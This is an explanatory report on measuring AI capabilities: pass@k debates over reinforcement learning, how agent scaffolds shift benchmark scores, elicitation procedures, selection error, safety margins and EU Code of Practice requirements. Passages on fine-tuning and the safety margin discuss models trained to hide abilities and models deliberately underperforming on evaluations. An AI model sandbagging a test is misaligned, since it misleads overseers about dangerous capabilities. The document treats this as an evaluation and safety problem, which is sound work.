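Developers train reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes successful kinds of output more likely. This usually raises the average success rate. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve any problems that the base model it started from could not.

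Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, since among the hardest school arithmetic problems that a base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer supported by valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They concede that random typing would eventually produce any solution,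 but the base models needed only 128 to 1,024 attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, take the opposite view and define capability by thresholds. A task is "null" for a model if the success rate is below 2.3%, the upper bound from zero successes in 128 attempts, and "feasible" if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. The researchers invented four symbol systems so that models could not have memorised the answers, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on problems requiring two to five operations in a row. After training, 22.6% of the tasks that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts became feasible, with an average success rate of about 60%.

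Their explanation is that small improvements multiply. If a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% gives 0.7^5, or 16.8%, which takes the problem from null to feasible although the model has learned no new kind of step. Here is how the same improvement looks at different values of k:

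| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 8 | 2% | 77% |
| 128 | 27% | Nearly 100% |
| 2,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Training seems to have created an ability when the base model gets eight attempts, but with 2,000 attempts the base model seems to have had it already. The two sides largely agree about what training does in such a case, but disagree about whether a solution that turns up once in 400 attempts counts as an ability. Neither threshold in the null-and-feasible scheme is a natural boundary. The model may have a success rate above zero on a null task, and it will still fail all eight attempts at a barely feasible task about a third of the time.

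This argument can't explain why a base model would overtake a trained one, since the trained model is never behind in the table. The base model can overtake only if training makes some problems harder for the model to solve. Wang and colleagues found that some of their models got worse at operations they had previously mastered. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. It treats training as a shift of probability among solution strategies that many problems share. Once strategies specialise, any change that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem, and the base model overtakes at large k if the losses reach the hardest problems. But the paper assumes that training only reweights strategies the base model already has, so it can't settle whether training could create new ones.

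It is also unclear how often base models overtake trained ones. Yang retested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, and required statistical evidence that the trained model led at first and later fell behind. Only one model narrowly met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, calls its own small experiment "decisive", but the fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 is equivalent to one problem in thirty.

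Token limits can also reverse the result. For one pair of models in Yang's study, the base model never overtook the trained model when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens. With 16,000 tokens it appeared to overtake it, but the statistical support was inadequate. With 32,000 the evidence was clear. The base model writes longer answers, so the 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of them, compared with 12% of the trained model's.

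Yang then gave four trained models 32,000 tokens on 1,060 new competition problems. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. The two with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss in up to 128 attempts. For each of the smaller models, the loss came from 33 problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. But each trained model also solved about a dozen problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts.

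Training could have opposite effects on problems that had looked equally hard. The base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training, one model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. On problems they no longer solved, the trained models finished their answers normally but gave the same wrong answer more than half of the time. Yang supplied the opening of a correct solution for nine of these problems, but even with 4,096 tokens of it, the model reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

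In another experiment, Yang trained one small base model in several ways and tested the resulting versions on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. With one attempt per problem, one of the four versions trained by reinforcement learning led the base model by 23 percentage points. All four fell behind it at around 200 attempts, but at 4,096 they trailed by only 10 to 17 problems, or about half a percentage point. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove some abilities, but in the best-controlled tests the loss is small compared with the gain in reliability. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

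*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) evaluates agents by both the number of attempts, k, and how much the agent may interact with its surroundings in each attempt, T, because some problems may be out of reach at a small T however often the agent tries. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI found that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A base model and a trained model that both failed it at 5 million tokens would look equally incapable at any feasible k.

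## How tools and agent scaffolds change the score

A language model needs a scaffold to carry out the actions it writes, such as opening a file or browsing a website. Scaffolds differ in their tools, how they divide planning from acting, and how much of the earlier work they keep in the model's context. These differences can change a score more than switching models does.

### The agent loop

Suppose an item asks which town in an attached spreadsheet grew fastest between 2010 and 2020. An agent would work on it roughly like this:

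1. The scaffold sends the model its context: the instructions, the question, a list of tools and the history of the run so far.
2. The model writes an action, such as a short program that opens the spreadsheet.
3. The scaffold runs the program and adds the result, which may be an error message, to the history.
4. The scaffold sends the updated context, and the model writes its next action.
5. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

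In symbols, if h is the history so far, the model's next action is

a = M(f(h))

where f is the scaffold's rule for choosing what the model sees. In a short run, f can pass on everything. In a long run the history outgrows the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, so the scaffold has to drop or summarise something.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately simple scaffold of this kind. Its three tools were a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Each run was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, so a task that needs 60 messages was impossible for any model. When the context filled up, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages other than the instructions, so an agent might have to rediscover something it had learned earlier.

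Small faults in a scaffold can also sharply lower a score. METR adapted a public version of the ReAct scaffold for a 2024 study, and METR's version performed very poorly until it included code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran for too long.

### Scores with and without tools

A tool can supply a fact the model doesn't know, do a calculation exactly, or let the model test its own answer, so allowing one can change what an item measures. In its 2024 study, METR let agents browse the web for the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but gave them no internet access for Fermi estimates, which require working out a rough figure from general knowledge. A search engine could turn a Fermi estimate into a test of looking things up.

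Developers often publish two scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, one with tools and one without. The difference between the two scores reflects the answers the tools corrected minus the answers they spoiled. If a model scores 40% without tools and 55% with web search, the search may have corrected 20 answers in every hundred and spoiled five. Some of the corrections may come from pages that reproduce the benchmark's answers. The score without tools is better evidence of what the model knows, while the score with tools is closer to what a user with the same tools would get.

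Scores that depend on the live web are also hard to repeat, because pages change and access can end. An agent that can't reach the web may fail a browsing task it would otherwise have solved. Saved copies of the relevant pages would make the test easier to repeat, but they would also make the right page much easier to find, so the scores wouldn't be directly comparable to those from the live web.

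### Three scaffolds on the same questions

The 28-point scaffold effect on GAIA mentioned earlier comes from an experiment in which Starace ran five models through three scaffolds.

*ReAct* is the plain loop described above.

*Planner-actor-rater* gives the model three roles. As planner, it writes a short list of next steps without using tools. As actor, it carries them out with tools and submits an answer. As rater, it either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, in which case the planner revises the plan.

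In *plan-then-execute*, the model writes a complete plan before using any tools. A fresh prompt then passes the plan to an executor, which has the tools. No rater checks the plan or the answer for mistakes.

Starace used 53 questions from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each. That made 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished. A software fault stopped some of the others. The table shows accuracy on Level 2 and leaves out the runs affected by the fault. The last column shows how the gap between the best and worst scaffold changes if those runs count as failures.

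| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute | Gap (points) | Gap with faulted runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 scores highest under ReAct, Opus under planner-actor-rater, and Gemini under plan-then-execute. The leads are small enough to be due to chance, but someone who saw only one scaffold's results would have no reason to doubt the ranking. Opus looks much weaker than GPT-5.5 under ReAct but about as good under either of the other scaffolds.

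Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The Level 1 results for the three Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps between scaffolds of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap of the three. One possible reason is that Opus got more than 80% of the easier questions right under every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little, while a poor scaffold can lower a strong model's score more on harder questions. But GPT-5.5 was the least sensitive model on Level 2, so stronger models aren't reliably more sensitive to their scaffold either.

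Making more tool calls didn't produce better results. On Level 2, agents averaged 22 tool calls under ReAct, compared with 9 under planner-actor-rater and 6 under plan-then-execute. When a tool call went wrong, they reached the right answer 38% of the time under ReAct, 57% under planner-actor-rater and 51% under plan-then-execute. Starace suggests that the rater may catch errors and that a written plan may survive a failed step, but doesn't test either explanation. Planning could also lower accuracy, as on Level 1, where Haiku scored 46% under ReAct and 23% under plan-then-execute.

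### How much of the gap is due to the scaffold

The size of the Opus gap depends on how one counts the runs affected by the software fault. Anthropic's web-fetching service returned an error code that its own client library couldn't read, which ended or damaged the run. This happened only to the Claude models, and only under the two scaffolds that plan. For Opus under planner-actor-rater, it affected 43 of the 258 runs on Level 2. Counting them all as failures penalizes the scaffold for a fault in other software. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. They might have succeeded less often, because the fault appeared after the software had trimmed web addresses from a run's history, which is more likely in long runs on hard questions. If half of the 43 had succeeded, Opus would have scored 78%, 22 points above its ReAct score.

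The ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor, so comparisons with it mix the effect of the tools with that of the loop. Planner-actor-rater and plan-then-execute had identical tools, and Opus's Level 2 accuracy differed by only 1 to 4 points between them, depending on how the faulted runs are treated. Most of the gap between ReAct and the other two could therefore come from the tools.

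Two other models still showed a clear difference between scaffolds when the tools were identical. Haiku scored 20 to 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with plan-then-execute. These results are the best evidence in the study that the structure of the loop matters, and they show that no single structure suits every model.

The gap for GPT-5.5 may be entirely due to chance. No two scaffolds differed significantly for this model, and random variation alone produces a small gap because the best score minus the worst can never be negative.

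Starace ran every model with reasoning off because pilot runs had shown that the cost of reasoning was hard to predict. A model that reasons before each action may already do much of what the planner role does, so the gaps could be smaller for the same models with reasoning on. The experiment didn't test this.

### Scaffolds, training and extra computation

METR's 2024 study compared the effect of scaffolds with that of training. METR tested versions of GPT-4 with four increasingly elaborate scaffolds on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions from GAIA, with 500,000 tokens for each task. The first scaffold offered only a command line and Python. The second used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. The fourth generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, which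 METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one.

With the basic scaffold, the original GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, succeeded on 30%. Switching that version to the most elaborate scaffold raised its score only to 38%, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once the model has had competent training.

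Starace's results don't contradict this, because METR was trying to improve a scaffold that already worked, while Starace measured the gap between the best and worst of three. METR also found that two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own basic one. It may be easier to lose points with a badly suited scaffold than to gain them with an elaborate one. METR's comparison with training probably also exaggerates training's effect, because its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model.

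Pimpale and colleagues found a much larger difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the items with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. But the leading public scaffolds often used more computation, and many were written with the benchmark in mind. They might, for example, have separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and trying again. The 29-point difference therefore includes the benefits of extra attempts and of human knowledge about the test, as well as any benefit from a better agent loop.

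The measured gap between a simple scaffold and the best known one also depends on how much work people have put into scaffolds for that benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the score on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would be 54% with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to far fewer people having worked on scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap may therefore just mean that nobody has built a good scaffold yet.

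Later models show similar differences on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with a public leaderboard. The forum post *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* compares entries that use the same model with different scaffolds. Scores differed by 15 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models at the top of the leaderboard were often a few points apart.

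### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

If a new scaffold raised every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and leaderboards could still show which model is best. Some readers take *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) as evidence for this. The study tests whether a small selection of tasks can predict an agent's result on the full benchmark, using eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

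In the most relevant test, Ndzomga chose the tasks and fitted the predictions using every scaffold except one, then tested the predictions on agents that used the remaining one. With the best method of selecting tasks, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. The predicted scores were much less accurate. They explained 65% of the variation in scores between agents, down from 90% when the fitting data included other agents with the same scaffold.

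But each agent in these rankings is a model combined with a scaffold. The result means that a few tasks can rank complete systems roughly correctly, even when their scaffold is new. It doesn't show whether the same models would rank in the same order under two different scaffolds.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested that directly on 22 benchmarks, including the ones Ndzomga took from a public leaderboard. They estimated how much of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between models and how much from the particular tasks and scaffolds. For a ranking of models, they define reliability as

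R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

Here t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V(model × task) and V(model × scaffold) measure how much the models' relative performance varies across tasks and across scaffolds. If a scaffold helps every model equally, its effect doesn't appear in the formula, because it doesn't change the models' ranking.

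Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by t but doesn't change V(model × scaffold)/s. If V(model × scaffold) equals V(model) and the benchmark has two scaffolds, R can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. With ten scaffolds, the ceiling would be 0.91.

Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. Adding unlimited similar tasks to the existing benchmarks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. The individual estimates are uncertain because most of the leaderboard's benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Still, the range for models is wide enough that a model ranking from one scaffold needs support from a second.

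*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored between 40% and 67% on the same 15 tasks, depending on the scaffold. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last of three models under another. But each task is worth nearly seven percentage points, and running each task only once added noise of about 13 points, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

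### When the scaffold solves the problem

A scaffold can contain so much of the solution that the model hardly contributes. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The strong model, called the builder, received 195 example questions with their answers. It could write any prompts or programs, try them on the examples and revise them, but the instructions told it not to hard-code the answers. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on a full set of 3,900 questions.

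GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across the four benchmarks with a plain prompt. Its mean over 57 runs with different scaffolds was 76.3%, and it reached 91.2% with the best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% with a plain prompt, so in these results a good scaffold raised the score more than a larger model did.

Much of the gain came from questions that the scaffold's code or rules answered without GPT-5.4-mini. BigToM's questions come from templates, and the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change, so a builder can write a program that finds the relevant sentence and applies the rule. In runs where Qian and colleagues could trace the source of each answer, code or fixed rules produced about 94% of the answers on BigToM, but only 36% on MuMA-ToM, where the questions involve free-form conversations. One scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7 scored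 87.9% while answering practically every question on all four benchmarks by rule, so its score gives almost no information about GPT-5.4-mini.

If code answers a share d of the questions with accuracy c, and the model answers the rest with accuracy m, then

score = d × c + (1 − d) × m

With d at 94%, raising the model's own accuracy on the remaining questions from 50% to 100% would add only 3 points. An evaluator who wants to measure the model therefore needs to report d, or run a different model in the same scaffold and check whether the score changes.

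Qian and colleagues don't consider it cheating to use such regularities, because the builder needs skill to find them from a few examples. That is a fair defence if the score is credited to the builder, but it doesn't justify crediting GPT-5.4-mini with 91% on theory of mind. It also doesn't show that the builder could track people's beliefs in a story that didn't follow the templates.

Some of the improvement came from changes other than replacing the model. Nearly every scaffold also ensured answers were in the right format, and many made the model reason step by step or extracted the relevant facts for it. These changes are closer to removing side demands than to supplying the solution, and they are less useful to a model that already does well without them. Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 76.1% and gained 11 points on average, almost entirely on BigToM. Its score fell in 9 of 20 combinations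 of builder and benchmark.

GPT-5.4-mini also raised its score by 17 to 22 points by writing scaffolds for itself. The same model wrote the rules and answered the remaining questions, so the result can more fairly be credited to it, although it had 195 solved examples to learn from. It is fairer still to credit an agent with its result when it writes a program during the test, with no solved examples and no ready-made solver in its scaffold.

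## How evaluators search for a model's best result, and what they report

Prompts, token budgets, repeated attempts and scaffolds all affect the score, so an evaluator who wants a model's best result has to try different combinations of them. If they try too few, the score understates what the model can do. If they try many settings on the same items and report the highest score, that score is partly due to luck.

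In March 2024 METR published guidelines on how to search for a model's best result. It called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. AISI has since written a checklist for its own staff. The most recent guidance is a July 2026 document from NAAIMES, which builds on AISI's protocol and a NIST publication. It mainly covers automatically marked tests and refers people who test agents to other documents, including one by METR. METR's 2024 guidelines are still useful for their detailed advice on failed runs.

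### A search from start to finish

NAAIMES advises evaluators to divide a benchmark's items into three separate sets before they start. They use an exploratory set of two to five items to see how the model behaves, and a *tuning set*, typically 70–80% of the items, to try out different settings. They don't look at the other 20–30%, the *held-out items*, until they have chosen the final settings. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark doesn't need to devote most of its items to tuning. For example, if the benchmark has 200 tasks in which an agent has to repair a faulty spreadsheet, the evaluator might explore with 4, tune on 150 and hold out 46.

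The evaluator then runs the model on the tuning items with simple settings to get a baseline for later scores. A surprisingly low baseline may mean that the company hosting the model is running a degraded version, for example one with lower numerical precision, so NAAIMES recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores. METR also suggests putting an older, familiar model through the same procedure. If its score is far from what others have found, the procedure is probably at fault.

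In the baseline run, the agent repairs 60 of the 150 spreadsheets. The evaluator reads the 90 failed runs. In 18 of them, the file tool cut off the last columns of the sheet. In 12, the agent stopped to ask the user a question, but there was no user to reply. In the remaining 60, it wrote a wrong formula. The evaluator fixes the tool, tells the agent to work without asking questions, and runs the tuning items again. Adding a reminder to recalculate the sheet before submitting it then helps a little more.

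| Stage | Items | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 150 tuning items | 60 (40%) |
| Tool repaired, no questions to the user | 150 tuning items | 78 (52%) |
| Reminder to recalculate | 150 tuning items | 87 (58%) |
| Final run | 46 held-out items | 24 (52%) |

Evaluators should report the 52% from the final run. Because that run had only 46 items, the score's 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 38% to 66%. Holding out more items would narrow the interval but leave fewer for finding faults.

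Reading the failed runs takes the most human time. NAAIMES tells evaluators to look for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, none of which show up in an average score. When there are too many runs to read, a program can search them for typical refusal phrases, or a language model can scan them. The evaluator should then compare a sample of the scanner's findings with human judgements.

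### Which failures to fix

METR sorts failures by how easily an evaluator could remove them. *Spurious failures* have little to do with the model's underlying ability. Examples include the cut-off columns and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can usually spot and correct such a failure, and the correction works on almost any set of tasks. *Real failures* have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or loses track of something it read earlier. *Tradeoffs* fall in between. An agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, and telling it to check less would help on this task but hurt on others.

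METR lets evaluators repair spurious failures even in the final run. They can fix the problem and run the task again, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success. They should try to reduce real failures on the tuning items, but any that occur in the final run still count as failures. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. The search can stop once the evaluator has removed the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, it can stop after the evaluator has dealt with the five most important.

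Counting spurious failures as successes can overstate the score, because a model that gets past the obstacle may still fail the task. In the spreadsheet example, 30 baseline runs failed for spurious reasons. Counting them all as successes would have raised the score to 60%, but when the evaluator fixed the problems and reran the items, the score rose only to 52%.

Repairing only failed runs also means that every judgement call raises the score, as METR intends. Its guidelines forbid evaluators to use their discretion to lower the total, and treat a significantly lower score after exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming. The rule makes sense when a low score would reassure people about a dangerous ability, but in a comparison between models it would favour whichever model had received more repairs. NAAIMES says evaluators should always score different models' outputs by the same rules,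 but may use different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

Evaluators also need to check for successes that aren't genuine. METR lists some warning signs, such as a score on one task far above the scores on others of similar difficulty, or results on a ten-point task that jump between 0 and 9. Another is a tuning score well above the final one, which may mean the evaluator fitted the settings too closely to the tuning items. The fall from 58% to 52% in the example is too small to worry about, since chance often produces a difference of that size with 46 items.

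### The luck in a best score

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. No prompt is better than any other, but the measured scores will still differ. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors above zero. The expected score of the best prompt is therefore

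60% + 1.87 × 4.9 points ≈ 69%

The extra nine points are *selection error*, which arises because the evaluator picks the prompt whose luck was best. It grows with the number of prompts and shrinks as the number of items increases:

| Prompts tried | Expected best score on 100 items | On 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 66% | 62% |
| 20 | 69% | 63% |
| 100 | 72% | 64% |

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an item that is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under the others. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the selection error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.75, this factor is one half and the expected best score is about 65%. If all the prompts solved the same items, there would be no selection error.

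Evaluators can remove this error by scoring the chosen prompt on held-out items. The winning prompt was lucky on the 100 items the evaluator used to choose it, and that luck doesn't carry over, so its expected score on new items is 60%. A prompt that really is better than the rest keeps its advantage on new items. NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

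Held-out items stop giving this protection once the evaluator uses their score to make another choice. An evaluator who changes the prompt after a disappointing final run and tries again has turned the held-out items into tuning items. Held-out items also help little if they come from the same templates as the tuning items. The scaffolds that answered BigToM's questions by rule would also have done well on new questions from the same templates.

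Readers can judge the likely selection error only if they know how many settings the evaluators compared. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every change they make, why they made it and how it affected the results, along with the settings they discarded. AISI has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments.

### Fine-tuning: revealing a skill or teaching it

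Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a set of examples, whereas prompts and scaffolds change only its inputs and how its outputs are used. METR recommends at least some fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and working as an agent. Further training can also remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, with few or no safety restrictions, partly so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

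*The Elicitation Game* provides evidence that fine-tuning can recover abilities that other methods miss. The researchers had trained the models to hide an ability, so they knew the models had it. On multiple-choice questions, prompts were enough to recover it. On programming tasks, when the researchers hid the ability with a more resistant method, only fine-tuning recovered it. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access. But abilities that researchers hid on purpose may behave differently from ones that ordinary tests miss.

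If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, it may have learned the skill from the training examples. Suppose a model translates a rare language badly, but does well after an evaluator fine-tunes it on 50 sentence pairs. Fifty sentences can't contain the vocabulary of a language, so the model must have known most of it already. If the evaluator had used 500,000 pairs, the model could have learned the language from them.

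An evaluator can test this more directly by checking whether the model also translates words that never occurred in the examples. The evaluator can also fine-tune a second model, known to lack the skill, on the same examples. If that model improves just as much, the examples are probably teaching the skill. No exact number of examples separates revealing a skill from teaching it, much as no natural boundary separated null tasks from feasible ones in the dispute over reinforcement learning.

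The distinction matters less for assessing danger. METR points out that people may fine-tune a model that its developer has released openly or that they have stolen. The risk then depends on how much data, money and skill they would need. A model that needs 50 examples to become dangerous is a more immediate concern than one that needs 500,000, whether or not it had the ability before fine-tuning.

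### A lower bound and a safety margin

The best score so far leaves open how much higher a longer search would go. In the notation of the formula for a score, let S* be the highest score that any conditions would produce:

S*(M, I) = the maximum of S(M, C, I) over all possible conditions C

No score under the tested conditions can exceed the maximum, S*, so the best score is a *lower bound* on it. The published figure only estimates that best score, so a cautious lower bound in the spreadsheet example would be 38%, the bottom of the confidence interval, rather than 52%. The bound also assumes that the agent didn't use a shortcut.

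A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound instead. No finite search can guarantee one, so developers add a *safety margin*, an allowance for what the test may have missed. Suppose a developer will take extra precautions if a model scores 80% on a test of some dangerous ability. The model scores 52%, but given sampling error, its true score could be as high as 66%. If outside teams have raised similar scores by up to 15 points after earlier releases, the developer has to allow for 81% and can't rule out that the model reaches the 80% threshold.

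The size of the margin depends partly on who might misuse the model. AISI considers how skilled different malicious actors are at elicitation, how well they know the subject and how much computing power they can afford. The margin also has to cover better scaffolds that people may write after release, fine-tuning if outsiders can obtain the model, and the chance that the model deliberately did badly on the test.

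METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance and that they believe their margin is large enough. It recommends testing these declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing later results with the projections. A record of such comparisons would show how large past margins should have been, and without one the 15-point margin in the example would be a guess.

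### What the EU and AI companies require

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. These providers can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, says that companies may comply in other ways and that the Commission's enforcement starts on August 2, 2026.

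Companies that sign the Code commit to elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Their methods must minimise the risks of underestimating the model and of the model deceiving the evaluator, for instance by underperforming on purpose. The Code lists thinking time, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning as examples of what to adjust. At a minimum, companies must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have.

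The Code sets no minimum number of prompts or tokens. A fixed minimum would soon be out of date, but without one, people can disagree about what counts as state of the art. The Code is more specific about resources, and suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks. Teams should also have computing power for long and repeated runs, access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

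The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties including under-elicitation, later improvements in the model's capabilities and the possible failure of safeguards. Before releasing a model, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the margin and describes how the company elicited the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Such samples can expose common marking errors, but if a fault affects one run in twenty, five samples will miss it about 77% of the time.

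Companies' own safety policies contain similar but vaguer promises. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one element they share is the intention to evaluate models without underestimating their full capabilities. METR (2025) has also drafted a template policy that follows the Code and includes state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, effective July 8) provides for risk reports and external review, which could let outsiders check how thorough the elicitation was.

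Companies vary widely in how much they disclose about elicitation. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what eight companies had reported about it for one recent model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned". Those five may have done elicitation work without reporting it, but outsiders can't judge whether a low score is reassuring without knowing what elicitation was done.

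Even the three more open companies reported methods that make their results hard to compare. Anthropic gave pass@5 results for questions on virology, OpenAI gave pass@12 for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would score 41% with 5 attempts, 72% with 12 and over 99% with 50. OpenAI also didn't say which of its evaluations used fine-tuned versions, scaffolds or special prompts.

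### How far academic papers lag behind

Much of the public evidence about AI in medicine, law and education comes from academic papers, which neither the Code nor company policies cover. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit found that few papers disclose all their settings, also measured how outdated the tested models were. In the September 2026 version, 12,668 of the 18,574 papers have usable data. For these, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, to compare the strongest model each paper tested with the best one available at the time of the test.

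The median paper tested a model 10.45 index points behind the best one available, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap between the tested and best available models grows by about four points a year.

These figures depend on when the tests took place, which only 18.4% of the full texts state. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if they assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 papers that state a test date and have an index score for their model, the median gap is 3.52 points. The 180-day assumption may be too short, or researchers who report test dates may tend to use newer models. Either way, the typical paper tests a model behind the best available, but it is unclear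 whether the gap is closer to 3 points or 10.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. Gringras and Salahshoor's main analysis treats "ChatGPT" with no version given as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early version. When they instead inferred the version from the date, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

The disclosure figures, such as the 21.2% of full texts that state whether a model's reasoning was on, may not hold for the literature as a whole, because only about a quarter of the audit's papers could be obtained and read in full. Half of those are on medicine, compared with 28% of the rest. Two people checked the data the language model extracted, but only for a sample of 231 papers. The keyword search also missed an estimated 40% of relevant papers in two large research areas.

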